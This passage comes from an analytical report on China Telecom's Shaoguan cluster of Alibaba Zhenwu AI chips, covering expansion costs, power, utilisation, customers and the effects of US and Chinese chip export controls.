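| V900 | 216 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 9 | 10,000 |

The last two columns rely on T-Head's statements that each chip has three times the performance of the one before. If those statements are correct, adding 10,000 V900s would give the cluster as much computing power as 100,000 810Es. Adding 90,000 V900s would multiply the cluster's computing power by 82. Until the builders name the model, the 100,000-chip figure is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power the expansion would add.

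Alibaba Cloud says a single M890 cluster can have up to 100,000 chips, and Wu gave a maximum of 500,000 for the V900. These are design limits. A customer still has to order that many chips, and T-Head has to make them.

An expansion using only 810Es seems unlikely. T-Head has little reason to use scarce foundry capacity on a chip with a third of the M890's performance, and China Telecom would need three times as many servers for the same work. However, 810Es could be easier for an outside buyer to get, because Alibaba reserves its flagship chips for training its own models and for close partners. This is particularly true if Alibaba replaces its own 810Es and has used ones to spare.

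### The cost of mixing generations

The existing 10,000 chips would be awkward to combine with newer ones. Alibaba's HPN 8.0 network can connect different types of chip, but a training job that used more than one type would still run at the pace of the slowest.

Suppose the builders add 90,000 M890s to the 10,000 810Es, and each M890 is three times as fast as an 810E. If the training software gives every chip the same amount of work, the M890s spend two-thirds of their time waiting, and the cluster delivers only 36% of its combined speed. Leaving the 810Es out of the job would be far better, because it would lose less than 4% of the combined speed.

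Engineers could recover that 4% by giving each 810E a third as much text. They would then have to divide the model in two different ways, because the 810E has less memory and works in groups of 16 chips, while the M890 supernodes that Alibaba rents out have 64. The M890 also supports MXFP4, a 4-bit number format new to the Zhenwu family, so a program that depends on it may not run properly on the older chips. The extra work would not be worth it for most customers. China Telecom would more likely use the new chips for training and keep the old ones for inference and small jobs.

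Buildings also have to accommodate several generations of chips. 钟 reported that Alibaba designed the power and cooling systems in Ulanqab as modules that can serve at least three generations. China Telecom has not said whether its Shaoguan building can do the same.

### Shaoguan as a computing hub

Shaoguan has data centres on this scale because of "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), a national plan to move computing out of China's crowded eastern cities to places with cheaper land and electricity. The plan has eight regional hubs containing ten groups of data centres. In February 2022 four government bodies, including the state planning agency, approved Shaoguan as the site for the Greater Bay Area's hub. The city is cheaper than Guangzhou or Shenzhen and close enough to serve them quickly, though it isn't in the west.

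In August, a deputy head of Shaoguan's planning bureau told Cailian Press that the city had 23 AI data centre projects under contract, with a total investment of more than 111.6 billion yuan. Six were operating, with room for 170,000 standard racks, and the city planned to have room for 300,000 by the end of the year. The official said a new data centre was usually ready for use eight to ten months after the land was acquired.

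Customers had awarded contracts for 3.1 gigawatts of computing in Shaoguan, 62 times as much as a year earlier. Chinese statistics usually count 2.5 kilowatts as one standard rack, so 170,000 racks equal about 425 megawatts and 300,000 racks equal about 750 megawatts. The contracts cover several times the capacity the city expected to have by the end of 2026. Tencent is building there, and ByteDance's Douyin plans to. A larger Zhenwu cluster would compete with these projects for grid connections and construction crews.

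Shaoguan has the lowest industrial electricity price in Guangdong. With the city's subsidy vouchers, computing there costs about as much as in western China, although electricity is more expensive. Cailian Press also reported that Shaoguan has far fewer skilled workers than Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and that the city still has to extend its dual power supply, which keeps a data centre running if one source fails.

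A signal from Shaoguan takes 1.3 milliseconds to reach Guangzhou and 1.66 to reach Shenzhen, so a round trip takes about three milliseconds, the figure in 黄 and 张 (2026), *液冷智算筑牢绿色根基 湾区3毫秒低时延赋能“国芯训国模”*. A planned data link would cut the delay by a further 30%. Users wouldn't notice three milliseconds, since an 810E takes about 26 to produce one token with a 32-billion-parameter model. But even the one-way delay to Guangzhou is more than 300 times the four microseconds that the builders give for the cluster's internal network, so the 100,000 chips would in practice have to be on the same site to work closely together.

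The city's computing capacity has grown quickly since the cluster opened. In July, 中国新闻网 quoted Shaoguan's Communist Party secretary as saying the city had five 10,000-card clusters in operation and 40,000 petaflops installed. By late October, 吴 put the totals at six clusters and 51,000 petaflops. Neither report gives the numerical precision for its petaflops figure.

A single new cluster like the Huawei one that opened in July would account for most of the rise of 11,000 petaflops. Adding 90,000 810Es would provide close to the full amount at the Xining rating, but that is almost certainly not the cause, because the city would hardly describe a 100,000-chip cluster as one more 10,000-card cluster.

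### The Shaoguan Ascend cluster

That Huawei cluster is the best guide to how fast China Telecom can build in Shaoguan and at what cost. It has 11,520 Ascend 910C chips and cost about 5.5 billion yuan, 东方财富网 reported. It is meant to use Chinese chips to train a Chinese model that has more than a trillion parameters and emphasizes writing code and acting autonomously. Liu Zhijun, a manager at China Telecom's Guangdong branch, said the cluster was mainly for research at first and could later run models for businesses in the Greater Bay Area, according to IT之家.

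The builders took 90 days to construct, test and start up the cluster, which they said was half the industry's usual time. They saved time by making pipes in advance and planning the power, cooling, chips and network together. Coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips. Large switches let the engineers connect the whole cluster with two layers of network equipment instead of three.

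At that pace, China Telecom would need about two years to add 90,000 chips if it built eight such clusters one after another, and much less if it built several at once. Construction speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### What 100,000 chips would cost

The 5.5 billion yuan investment works out to about 480,000 yuan for each of the 11,520 chips, including its share of the network, cooling and other equipment. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost about 48 billion yuan, or roughly $7 billion. That is more than 40% of the total investment in Shaoguan's 23 projects. The remaining 90,000 chips would account for about 43 billion yuan.

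This is only a rough guide, mainly because the 810E is a much weaker chip than the Ascend 910C and should be cheaper. At the Ascend cluster's rate of about 610,000 yuan per petaflops, 100,000 810Es would cost 7 to 19 billion yuan, depending on which estimate of the chip's speed is right. M890s or V900s would cost more per chip but probably less for the same computing power.

The Ascend cluster also predates September's rise in Chinese AI chip prices. Its published total has no breakdown, so it may leave out the building or the grid connection.

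Yang Lin, an analyst at the Chinese brokerage Guotai Haitong, told the *China Securities Journal* that the network, cooling, power supply and racks of a 100,000-card cluster now cost more than its AI chips. If that is true of Shaoguan, a 100,000-chip cluster there would cost more than ten times as much as a 10,000-chip one.

### How much power it would need

No official figure for the cluster's electricity use is available, but a simple formula gives an estimate:

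site power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × PUE

100,000 chips would need an estimated 75 to 100 megawatts. This assumes that each 810E uses its reported 400 watts, though that figure may be unreliable, and that host processors, network equipment and fans might add 50% to 100%. It also assumes a power usage effectiveness (a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment) of 1.248, the figure for China Unicom's data centre in Shaoguan, according to Cailian Press.

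Newer chips would probably need more power. T-Head has not published the power consumption of the M890 or the V900, but if each chip used 1,000 watts, the site would need about 190 to 250 megawatts. That is at most about 8% of the 3.1 gigawatts that customers have contracted for in Shaoguan.

The estimate for the 810E corresponds to 24,000 to 32,000 standard racks, or about a tenth of the 300,000 the city planned to have by the end of 2026. However, a server with 16 chips would use roughly 10 to 13 kilowatts, as much as four or five standard racks, so China Telecom would need halls with stronger power supplies and cooling than ordinary rooms have.

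Electricity would be a small part of the total cost. A site that used 100 megawatts all year would consume 876 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about 440 million yuan, less than 1% of the estimated 48 billion yuan cost of building the cluster.

### Other 100,000-chip projects

Sugon's Dawning 8000 in Zhengzhou, in central China, shows that a Chinese company can assemble a domestic system of this size. It went into service on 10 July 2026 as part of a national supercomputing network. Its internal network can connect more than 110,000 cards, with a latency of 0.9 microseconds. The chips sit in coolant that boils and carries away their heat, and the system has a PUE of 1.04, well below China Unicom's in Shaoguan.

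Using all the chips for one job has been harder. More than 70 applications have run on 10,000 of the system's cards, according to 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), and a leading Chinese developer has completed the main phase of training for several models at that scale. But Li Bin, the Sugon vice-president, told the *China Securities Journal* that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. He presumably meant Chinese systems, since xAI built Colossus to train single models on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

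Li said that moving from 10,000 to 100,000 cards involved more than multiplying by ten. He said that improving a model's performance was hard even with 100,000 cards, and that Sugon needed to work with model developers on better algorithms.

In the example of a model with 100 billion parameters, 10,000 chips hold 125 copies, each of which processes 64,000 tokens per step, and a step takes about eight seconds. On 100,000 chips there are 1,250 copies, and each gets only 6,400 tokens. The arithmetic then takes 0.8 seconds, but the chips still need about 0.1 seconds to exchange their gradients, because each chip sends as much data as before.

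Pipeline parallelism loses more efficiency. If the software still processes about 2,000 tokens at a time, each copy of the model has only three portions of text, instead of 32, to pass through its five groups of chips. The chips would then be idle for more than half of each step, compared with 11% on the smaller cluster.

Engineers can avoid this by giving each copy of the model as much text as before, so that a step covers 80 million tokens instead of eight million. The chips stay busy, but training updates the model's parameters only a tenth as often for the same amount of text. Beyond a certain size, a larger step improves the model little more than a smaller one, so much of the extra computing is wasted.

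A cluster ten times as large would also have about ten times as many link failures.

On 9 September 2026, the cloud business of the Chinese retailer JD.com and the chip company Moore Threads announced plans for another cluster of 100,000 domestic GPUs. It will train JD's own models and serve other companies, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). Moore Threads says its existing clusters range from thousands to tens of thousands of GPUs, so it too has yet to build one this large. Two days before the announcement, China's industry ministry published a five-year plan calling for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more cards, so an expansion in Shaoguan would fit national policy.

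China Telecom could use 100,000 chips without solving the problems Li described. Most customers who rent from it need only a small part of a cluster, so it could serve them from ten separate clusters of 10,000 chips. It could add these one at a time, using whichever Zhenwu model T-Head could supply, although the site would then have 100,000 chips in total rather than the single 100,000-chip cluster announced in April.

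## Who uses the cluster and who pays for it

Neither Alibaba nor China Telecom has published a customer's name, a rental price or an occupancy rate for the Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster. Chinese demand for AI computing is so strong in late 2026 that most of the chips are probably rented out. It is less clear how many users chose Zhenwu freely and pay full price.

### Reported users and rental terms

According to NDTV, Alibaba said at the launch that the healthcare and advanced manufacturing industries were already using the cluster. Quartz wrote only that the site "can serve" such industries. The cluster had apparently gone online four days before the announcement, so any users then were probably trying it out or had taken part in testing. Neither Alibaba nor China Telecom appears to have identified those users since.

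Small and medium-sized businesses can rent capacity through China Telecom's platform by the hour or by chip usage, according to w.media. These terms suit a company that needs a server for a few days to adapt an existing model to its own data. Large customers usually negotiate long contracts, so the terms are weaker evidence of who uses most of the 10,000 chips.

The two industries Alibaba mentioned don't show whether the demand is commercial, because most large hospitals in China are public and the state owns many large manufacturers.

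### What China Telecom gains

China Telecom needs a new source of growth. Its revenue rose by only 0.1% in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*. It then fell by 3.9% in the first half of 2026, partly because of a tax change, as 张 (2026) reported in *中国电信2026年半年报*. The cloud unit's revenue growth also slowed, from 67.9% in 2023 to 17.1% in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026), and then to 7.8% in the first half of 2026.

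Revenue from AI computing grew by 95% in the same half-year, while revenue from AI data centres, which provide space, power and connections, grew by 9.3%. China Telecom takes part in the much faster-growing business by operating the Shaoguan cluster itself instead of leasing a hall to Alibaba.

The company is also shifting its investment toward computing. It plans to spend 73 billion yuan on equipment and buildings in 2026, less than in 2025, but computing's share will rise to 35%, 中财网 reported. That share is about 26 billion yuan, 26% more than in 2025.

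Zhenwu also gives China Telecom an alternative to Huawei. A second supplier is useful when chips are scarce and prices are rising.

### What Alibaba gains

Alibaba gets a customer that provides the building, the electricity and the staff, which matters because Alibaba's own spending is already very high. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all spent more cash than they brought in, for the first time on record. Their combined capital spending had more than doubled in a year, to $20 billion.

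China Telecom also has customers that Alibaba may find harder to reach, such as government offices and state companies that already buy network services from it. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the state-owned carriers hold a third of China's data centre capacity. T-Head's planned listing gives Alibaba another reason to want a buyer like China Telecom, because investors will want to see that companies outside the group buy T-Head's chips. Alibaba expects the listing to raise T-Head's profile with customers and suppliers, Yicai Global reported.

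The contract between the two companies is not public. China Telecom probably bought the chips outright, since it owns the site and was a T-Head customer by May, but Alibaba could instead receive a share of the rent. The table is based on an assumed purchase and compares it with Alibaba's usual business of renting out Zhenwu chips itself, as it does with the M890 in Ulanqab.

| | Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster | Alibaba's own cloud |
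|---|---|---|
| Company that rents to users | China Telecom | Alibaba Cloud |
| Alibaba's income | Payment for the chips and systems, perhaps with later service fees | Rent for as long as customers stay |
| Company that loses money on idle chips | China Telecom | Alibaba |
| Other work for idle chips | China Telecom's own models and services | Qwen, online shopping and Alibaba's other services |

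If China Telecom did buy the chips, Alibaba has been paid whether or not anyone uses them. T-Head's shipment figures are therefore evidence of sales, but give little indication of how heavily the chips are used after a carrier installs them.

China Telecom's cloud business competes with Alibaba Cloud, so some of the companies that rent Zhenwu chips in Shaoguan might otherwise have rented them from Alibaba.

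### The precedent in Shanghai

China Telecom had already built a public computing service around domestic chips in Shanghai. Its Shanghai branch launched the service in January 2024 with the government of the city's Xuhui district, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China's first domestic liquid-cooled 10,000-card computing power cluster started construction* (2024). The Shanghai cluster, which has 10,000 cards, opened two months later in Lingang, on the city's south-eastern edge, as part of a planned 15,000-card centre.

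Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) announced that eight partners had signed up as the first users, but did not name them or say how much capacity they would rent. It also described three layers of software. Xirang (息壤) pools capacity from many data centres, including other companies', and sends customers' jobs to it. Yunxiao (云骁) manages the chips in a cluster and detects faults. Huiju (慧聚) provides tools for training and running models.

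The Zhenwu cluster probably uses the same system, since China Telecom rents out its capacity through an online platform. If so, a business that only wants to run a standard model could use Zhenwu chips without asking for them. Such use would be evidence that the chips work well enough, but not that customers prefer them.

### Zhenwu's customers elsewhere

Zhenwu chips have many customers outside Shaoguan. Caixin reported in February that the 810E had more than 400 customers, including the electricity company State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker XPeng, and that demand had exceeded supply over the previous year. Eddie Wu has said that outside clients use more than 60% of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud.

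Wu's percentage is evidence against the suspicion that Alibaba is almost the only user of its own chips. But it covers only chips in Alibaba Cloud, so it probably leaves out Shaoguan, and "outside" clients include government bodies and state companies. The customer count is also a poor measure of growth, because T-Head's figure was already over 400 in January and Yicai Global was still using it in November.

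The two figures give a rough idea of the size of a typical customer. If all 560,000 Zhenwu chips shipped by April were in Alibaba Cloud, 60% of them would be 336,000, or about 840 for each of 400 customers. About a dozen customers of that size would fill the Shaoguan cluster. The real average is probably lower, because carriers have some of the chips.

### Public-sector demand

w.media reported that government and city administration systems are adopting domestic computing faster than other sectors because of their security requirements, and experts cited by NDTV give the same explanation. Beijing has also issued guidance against foreign AI chips in data centres that receive state funds. Caixin named three customers, of which State Grid and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are public institutions and XPeng is a private company. Three of 400 customers are too few to estimate what share of them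 are public, especially since T-Head had good reason to publicise its most prestigious clients.

China Telecom, the first customer in Shaoguan, is a state-owned company. Its decision to install 10,000 Zhenwu chips may have been a sound investment, but it also followed national policy, so the purchase alone doesn't show that businesses want the chips.

Public money can also support private use, as with Shaoguan's computing vouchers. Sixth Tone reported that a new data centre in Zhengzhou was giving free vouchers to local technology companies. A private company that pays with vouchers counts as a commercial customer even though the city pays part of the bill.

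Public demand still has value. A hospital that must keep patient records on Chinese equipment has work for the chips and may be a more reliable customer than a start-up. But it would rent them even if they were slower or more expensive than the foreign alternative, so its business is weak evidence that Zhenwu is competitive.

### Idle computing centres in 2025

Many Chinese computing centres have struggled to find users after opening. In March 2025, AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* summarised an investigation by Caiwei Chen of *MIT Technology Review*, who found that many newly built centres were empty. Chinese news outlets had reported that up to 80% of the country's new computing resources were unused.

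A Reuters story that July, carried by Malay Mail (2025), described the same problem. Thousands of data centres backed by local governments had created a glut of capacity, and the state planning agency was assessing the whole sector. Developing Telecoms, drawing on the same story, reported that utilisation was as low as 20% to 30% and that investors had cancelled more than 100 projects in 2024. The industry ministry was working with China Telecom and the other two state carriers on a network to sell the surplus.

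The figure of "up to 80%" is the top of a range, and "as low as" 20% describes the worst centres, so neither is a national average. Both figures predate the Shaoguan cluster by about a year, and the market has since changed.

### The shortage in 2026

By mid-2026, chip companies and investors were describing a severe shortage. Zhou Zhifeng of the venture capital firm Qiming told Yang that servers once priced at 3 million yuan now cost more than 10 million. He said that one large Chinese technology company had spent over 50 billion yuan on computing in 2025 and had budgeted six times as much for 2026. He also said that running finished models now required more computing than training new ones, which favors a cluster of 810Es.

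Zhou invests in this industry, but rental prices support his view, since a glut would have pushed them down. The monthly rent for a server with Nvidia H100 chips in the Beijing region instead rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, 中财网 reported on 5 December.

Some capacity is nevertheless idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that lower- and mid-tier chips remain underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November that "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". He explained that training needs large clusters while inference needs small portions of them, that demand drops outside peak hours, and that places with cheap electricity often lack customers (*China's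 Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Yicai Global, 2026).

Everlyn and colleagues found high vacancy in Chinese data centres, a separate problem from idle chips, despite a shortage of AI computing. They trace both the vacancy and the shortage to an industry that first built for many small tenants. Older halls are often unsuitable for AI. Dong Longfei of Moore Threads told Yang that an ordinary rack used 6 kilowatts two or three years ago, while a dense AI rack can now use 48.

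AI computing capacity is mostly in short supply now, though there is some surplus among weaker chips and badly located sites. Shaoguan is well located, but the 810E is a risk because it is at best a mid-tier chip by 2026 standards, and customers who can get an M890 will probably prefer one.

### Whether the rent could cover the cost

Rents also show how much of the cluster must be rented out to recover its cost. If an H100 server has the usual eight chips, November's rent is about 145,000 yuan a year for each petaflops at 16-bit precision. The Shaoguan Ascend cluster cost about 610,000 yuan per petaflops to build. At those rates, a fully rented cluster would recover its construction cost in about four years, but one that was 30% rented would take about 14, far longer than AI chips usually stay competitive.

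The Zhenwu cluster's actual payback period is probably longer, because the calculation leaves out electricity and staff, and customers are likely to pay less for the same amount of computing on a Zhenwu chip than on an H100, which has better software. At June's rent, the cluster would have taken about six years to pay for itself even with every chip rented. China Telecom therefore needs to keep most of the chips rented at close to today's high prices, unless it values the cluster for other reasons.

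### The figure that would decide the question

China Telecom publishes a utilisation rate for its AI computing as a whole, which was 94% in the first half of 2026, according to 张. The company has 70.8 exaflops of its own AI capacity. If that is a 16-bit figure, the Zhenwu cluster provides only about 2% to 4% of it. The company could therefore have reached 94% with the cluster idle, as long as the rest of its capacity was 96% to 98% utilised.

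The 94% also probably measures how much capacity customers have reserved. Well-run training jobs reach from less than half to about two-thirds of a chip's theoretical maximum arithmetic speed, so the figure can't be the share of that maximum in use. Zheng proposed separate rates for chips installed, chips allocated to customers and chips steadily doing productive work, and considered the last the most important.

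The most useful figure for Shaoguan would be the share of the cluster's chip-hours that private customers use and pay for without subsidies. Ten thousand chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If 94% of those hours were used, and public bodies and subsidised users accounted for three-quarters of that use, the commercial share would be about 24%. If public bodies and subsidised users accounted for a fifth, it would be about 75%. Private customers may still choose Zhenwu because they can't get Nvidia's chips, but they would be spending their own money, so a high share that lasted beyond the first contracts would be strong evidence of commercial demand.

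## What the cluster shows about US export controls

The Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster shows that a Chinese data centre can replace Nvidia's chips with domestic designs. It does not show whether US export controls have left China with more computing power or less. By the time the cluster opened, the Chinese government was also keeping Nvidia's chips out, so both US and Chinese policies helped to produce it.

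### US limits on chips sold to China

The controls date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, has expanded them several times since. The controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

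The first rules combined a limit on processing power with a limit on the speed of the links between chips, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.) BIS measures processing power with a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillion operations a second × bits per number

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives its score of 4,992. The 2022 rules restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and also had links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made the A800 from the A100, and the H800 from the newer H100, by slowing the links and leaving the computing speed unchanged.

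| Chip | TPP | Link between chips | Sale to China under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Restricted since October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Allowed until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | Allowed until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Allowed until April 2025, and again from that summer |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Possible with a licence since January 2026 |
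| Zhenwu 810E, for comparison | 1,900 to 5,000 (estimate) | 700 GB/s | Not applicable |

The rules had a large gap because they allowed the H800, which had the full arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chip. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, according to CSIS (2025).

BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the link test and adding a limit on a chip's performance per square millimetre. It also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score is just under 2,400, one of the new thresholds.

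In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of foreign buyers that exporters need a special licence to supply, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

Policy on finished chips then loosened. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer. According to Patel and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said sales had to resume to restart Chinese shipments of rare-earth materials. In December, President Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in exchange for 25% of the proceeds, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*.

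A BIS rule put that decision into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews each application for such licences individually, instead of presuming that it will refuse. Exporters must certify that US supply is sufficient, have the chips tested in the United States and check who will use them, including remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that by mid-May the US government had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, but no chips had shipped.

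### Chips used abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips in other countries. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said in guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips are going. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, according to Quartz (2026).

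That guidance covered chips that Chinese companies buy, but many companies rent them instead. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting, and BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced US chips for a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes more than 12 million TPP in total. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

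Twelve million TPP is 750 petaflops at 16-bit precision, or about 760 H200s. The Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster has between 19 and 50 million TPP. A foreign data centre can therefore rent Chinese customers computing power equal to between a quarter and three-fifths of the Shaoguan cluster before the rule applies. That is enough to adapt a model or serve a moderate number of users, but far too little to train a leading model.

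The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to US-headquartered companies. It could affect T-Head directly by tightening the checks that foreign foundries and packaging companies must make before producing advanced chips for Chinese designers.

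### Beijing's restrictions

Quartz reported that the Chinese government has told the country's largest technology companies, including Alibaba, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Separate guidance bars foreign AI chips from data centres that receive any state funding. Beijing does not appear to have published either instruction, so the exact terms and exceptions are uncertain.

Chinese officials have also stopped chips that the United States was willing to sell. In 2025 they quietly blocked the H20, according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say*. In January 2026 they told customs agents to block the H200, according to a Reuters report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. Officials were discussing exemptions for university research. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 still includes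 no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Because China Telecom is state-owned, the Chinese guidance would probably have kept it from filling a new data centre like Shaoguan's with Nvidia chips even if Washington had lifted every control. At the speed implied by the Xining contract, the Zhenwu 810E is slower at arithmetic than the H20, which Nvidia was allowed to sell in China for most of the two years before the cluster opened, so US limits on speed can't fully explain the choice of Zhenwu. Chinese policy and fear of losing foreign supplies are at least as likely to be reasons.

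Beijing's policy may be a response to Washington's. Chinese companies have lost access to foreign chips several times, which gives Beijing good reason to want domestic ones even when foreign sales resume. But China was pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors long before 2022. Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 and announced the unit's first AI chip in 2019. A large chip usually takes two or three years to design, so if the 810E dates from early 2024, as T-Head's roadmap indicates, work on it may have started before the first controls.

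### The case that controls created a protected market

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had given Chinese competitors the motivation and government support to develop faster. Nvidia stood to gain from looser rules, but others with no such stake have drawn a similar conclusion. The Shaoguan cluster came out of a push for domestic chips, which Quartz called a direct consequence of US and Chinese restrictions.

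Chinese AI chip production has grown. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. Over the same period, China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from more than 20% to about 5%, according to Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*, and Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had dropped to zero.

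Phone processors are a useful comparison because US rules bar Huawei, but not Oppo or Xiaomi, from using TSMC. Oppo and Xiaomi still use TSMC, while Huawei has its phone processors made at SMIC in China. This suggests that losing a foreign supplier pushes companies towards domestic ones, and that many would otherwise stay with the better foreign product.

The Shenzhen cluster that opened in late March 2026 is a larger example of substitution than the one in Shaoguan. It provides 11,000 petaflops from Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and is connected to an older 3,000-petaflop cluster, w.media reported. If the 11,000-petaflop figure is for 16-bit numbers, the new cluster alone has about four to nine times the computing power of the Zhenwu cluster.

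The Shenzhen figure is hard to reconcile with a cluster of 10,000 cards. At 781 trillion operations a second each, 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would provide about 7,800 petaflops. Either the cluster has about 14,000 chips or its builders used another measure. Analysts have found foreign parts in 910Cs, so although the cluster doesn't use Nvidia's design, it probably still depends on some foreign manufacturing.

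There is little sign so far that lost Chinese sales are weakening American chip companies, as Huang argues they would. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than twice the figure a year earlier. It might have sold even more with access to China, but the lost sales have not visibly limited its ability to develop new chips.

### The case that controls work

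Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that the controls had limited China's chip production, and argued for stricter enforcement, particularly on high-bandwidth memory. McGuire reached a similar conclusion from the two companies' product plans.

Epoch AI puts Huawei's output for 2026 at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, measured by TPP, and Nvidia's at 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the company makes only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia. TPP is calculated at the precision that gives each chip its highest score, which favours Nvidia's newest chips because they are exceptionally fast with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's lead in ordinary 16-bit training is therefore smaller, but still large.

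These figures leave out T-Head and other Chinese designers. If all 560,000 Zhenwu chips shipped by April 2026 had the estimated speed of the 810E, they would equal about 70,000 to 180,000 H100s. That is less than 1% of Nvidia's output for 2026, and T-Head took about two years to ship them. If all other Chinese designers together matched Huawei, China's total would still be about 8% of Nvidia's.

At the rate Epoch AI estimates, Nvidia takes about four hours to produce as much computing power as the Shenzhen cluster has, and between 30 and 75 minutes to produce as much as the Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster has.

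Huawei has nevertheless adapted better than Patel and colleagues expected. They predicted that, without smuggled memory, Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025, because Chinese factories could supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI similarly estimates 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. But it also expects 750,000 with slower memory that is easier to obtain, 430,000 with memory stockpiled or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory.

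The adaptation reduced the computing power of each chip, from about four-fifths of an H100's for the 910C to about half for the chip with slower memory. As a result, Huawei will produce almost twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, but their total computing power will be only about 50% higher.

### What Chinese developers say about Nvidia's chips

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, even when they have domestic ones. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same report says that the new rule could push the release of Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. Z.ai has access to a one-gigawatt data centre of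 Chinese chips, so the possible delay suggests that domestic capacity does not yet replace what a developer can rent abroad.

Alibaba designed the Zhenwu chips but reportedly still paid to use Nvidia's chips abroad. The Business Times cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia.

These accounts don't isolate the effect of chip controls. GLM-5.5 was already late before the November rule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also treats chip controls and the barriers to distillation together. Developers who want looser rules may have reason to exaggerate the harm, although those who want to reassure investors have reason to play it down.

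DeepSeek's experience supports both sides. Patel and colleagues reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still served most of its users with Western hardware in 2025. But according to Blockport, DeepSeek adapted V4, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips for both training and inference. The controls apparently slowed DeepSeek but also made it do the work that will let later models run on Chinese hardware.

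Smugglers have brought more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to SemiAnalysis, as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment uses 1.4 kilowatts, a typical figure for an H100, that is more than a million chips, with more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. The controls are therefore far from fully effective, but buyers who accept the risk and expense of smuggled chips evidently don't regard Chinese ones as full substitutes.

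### Two kinds of control

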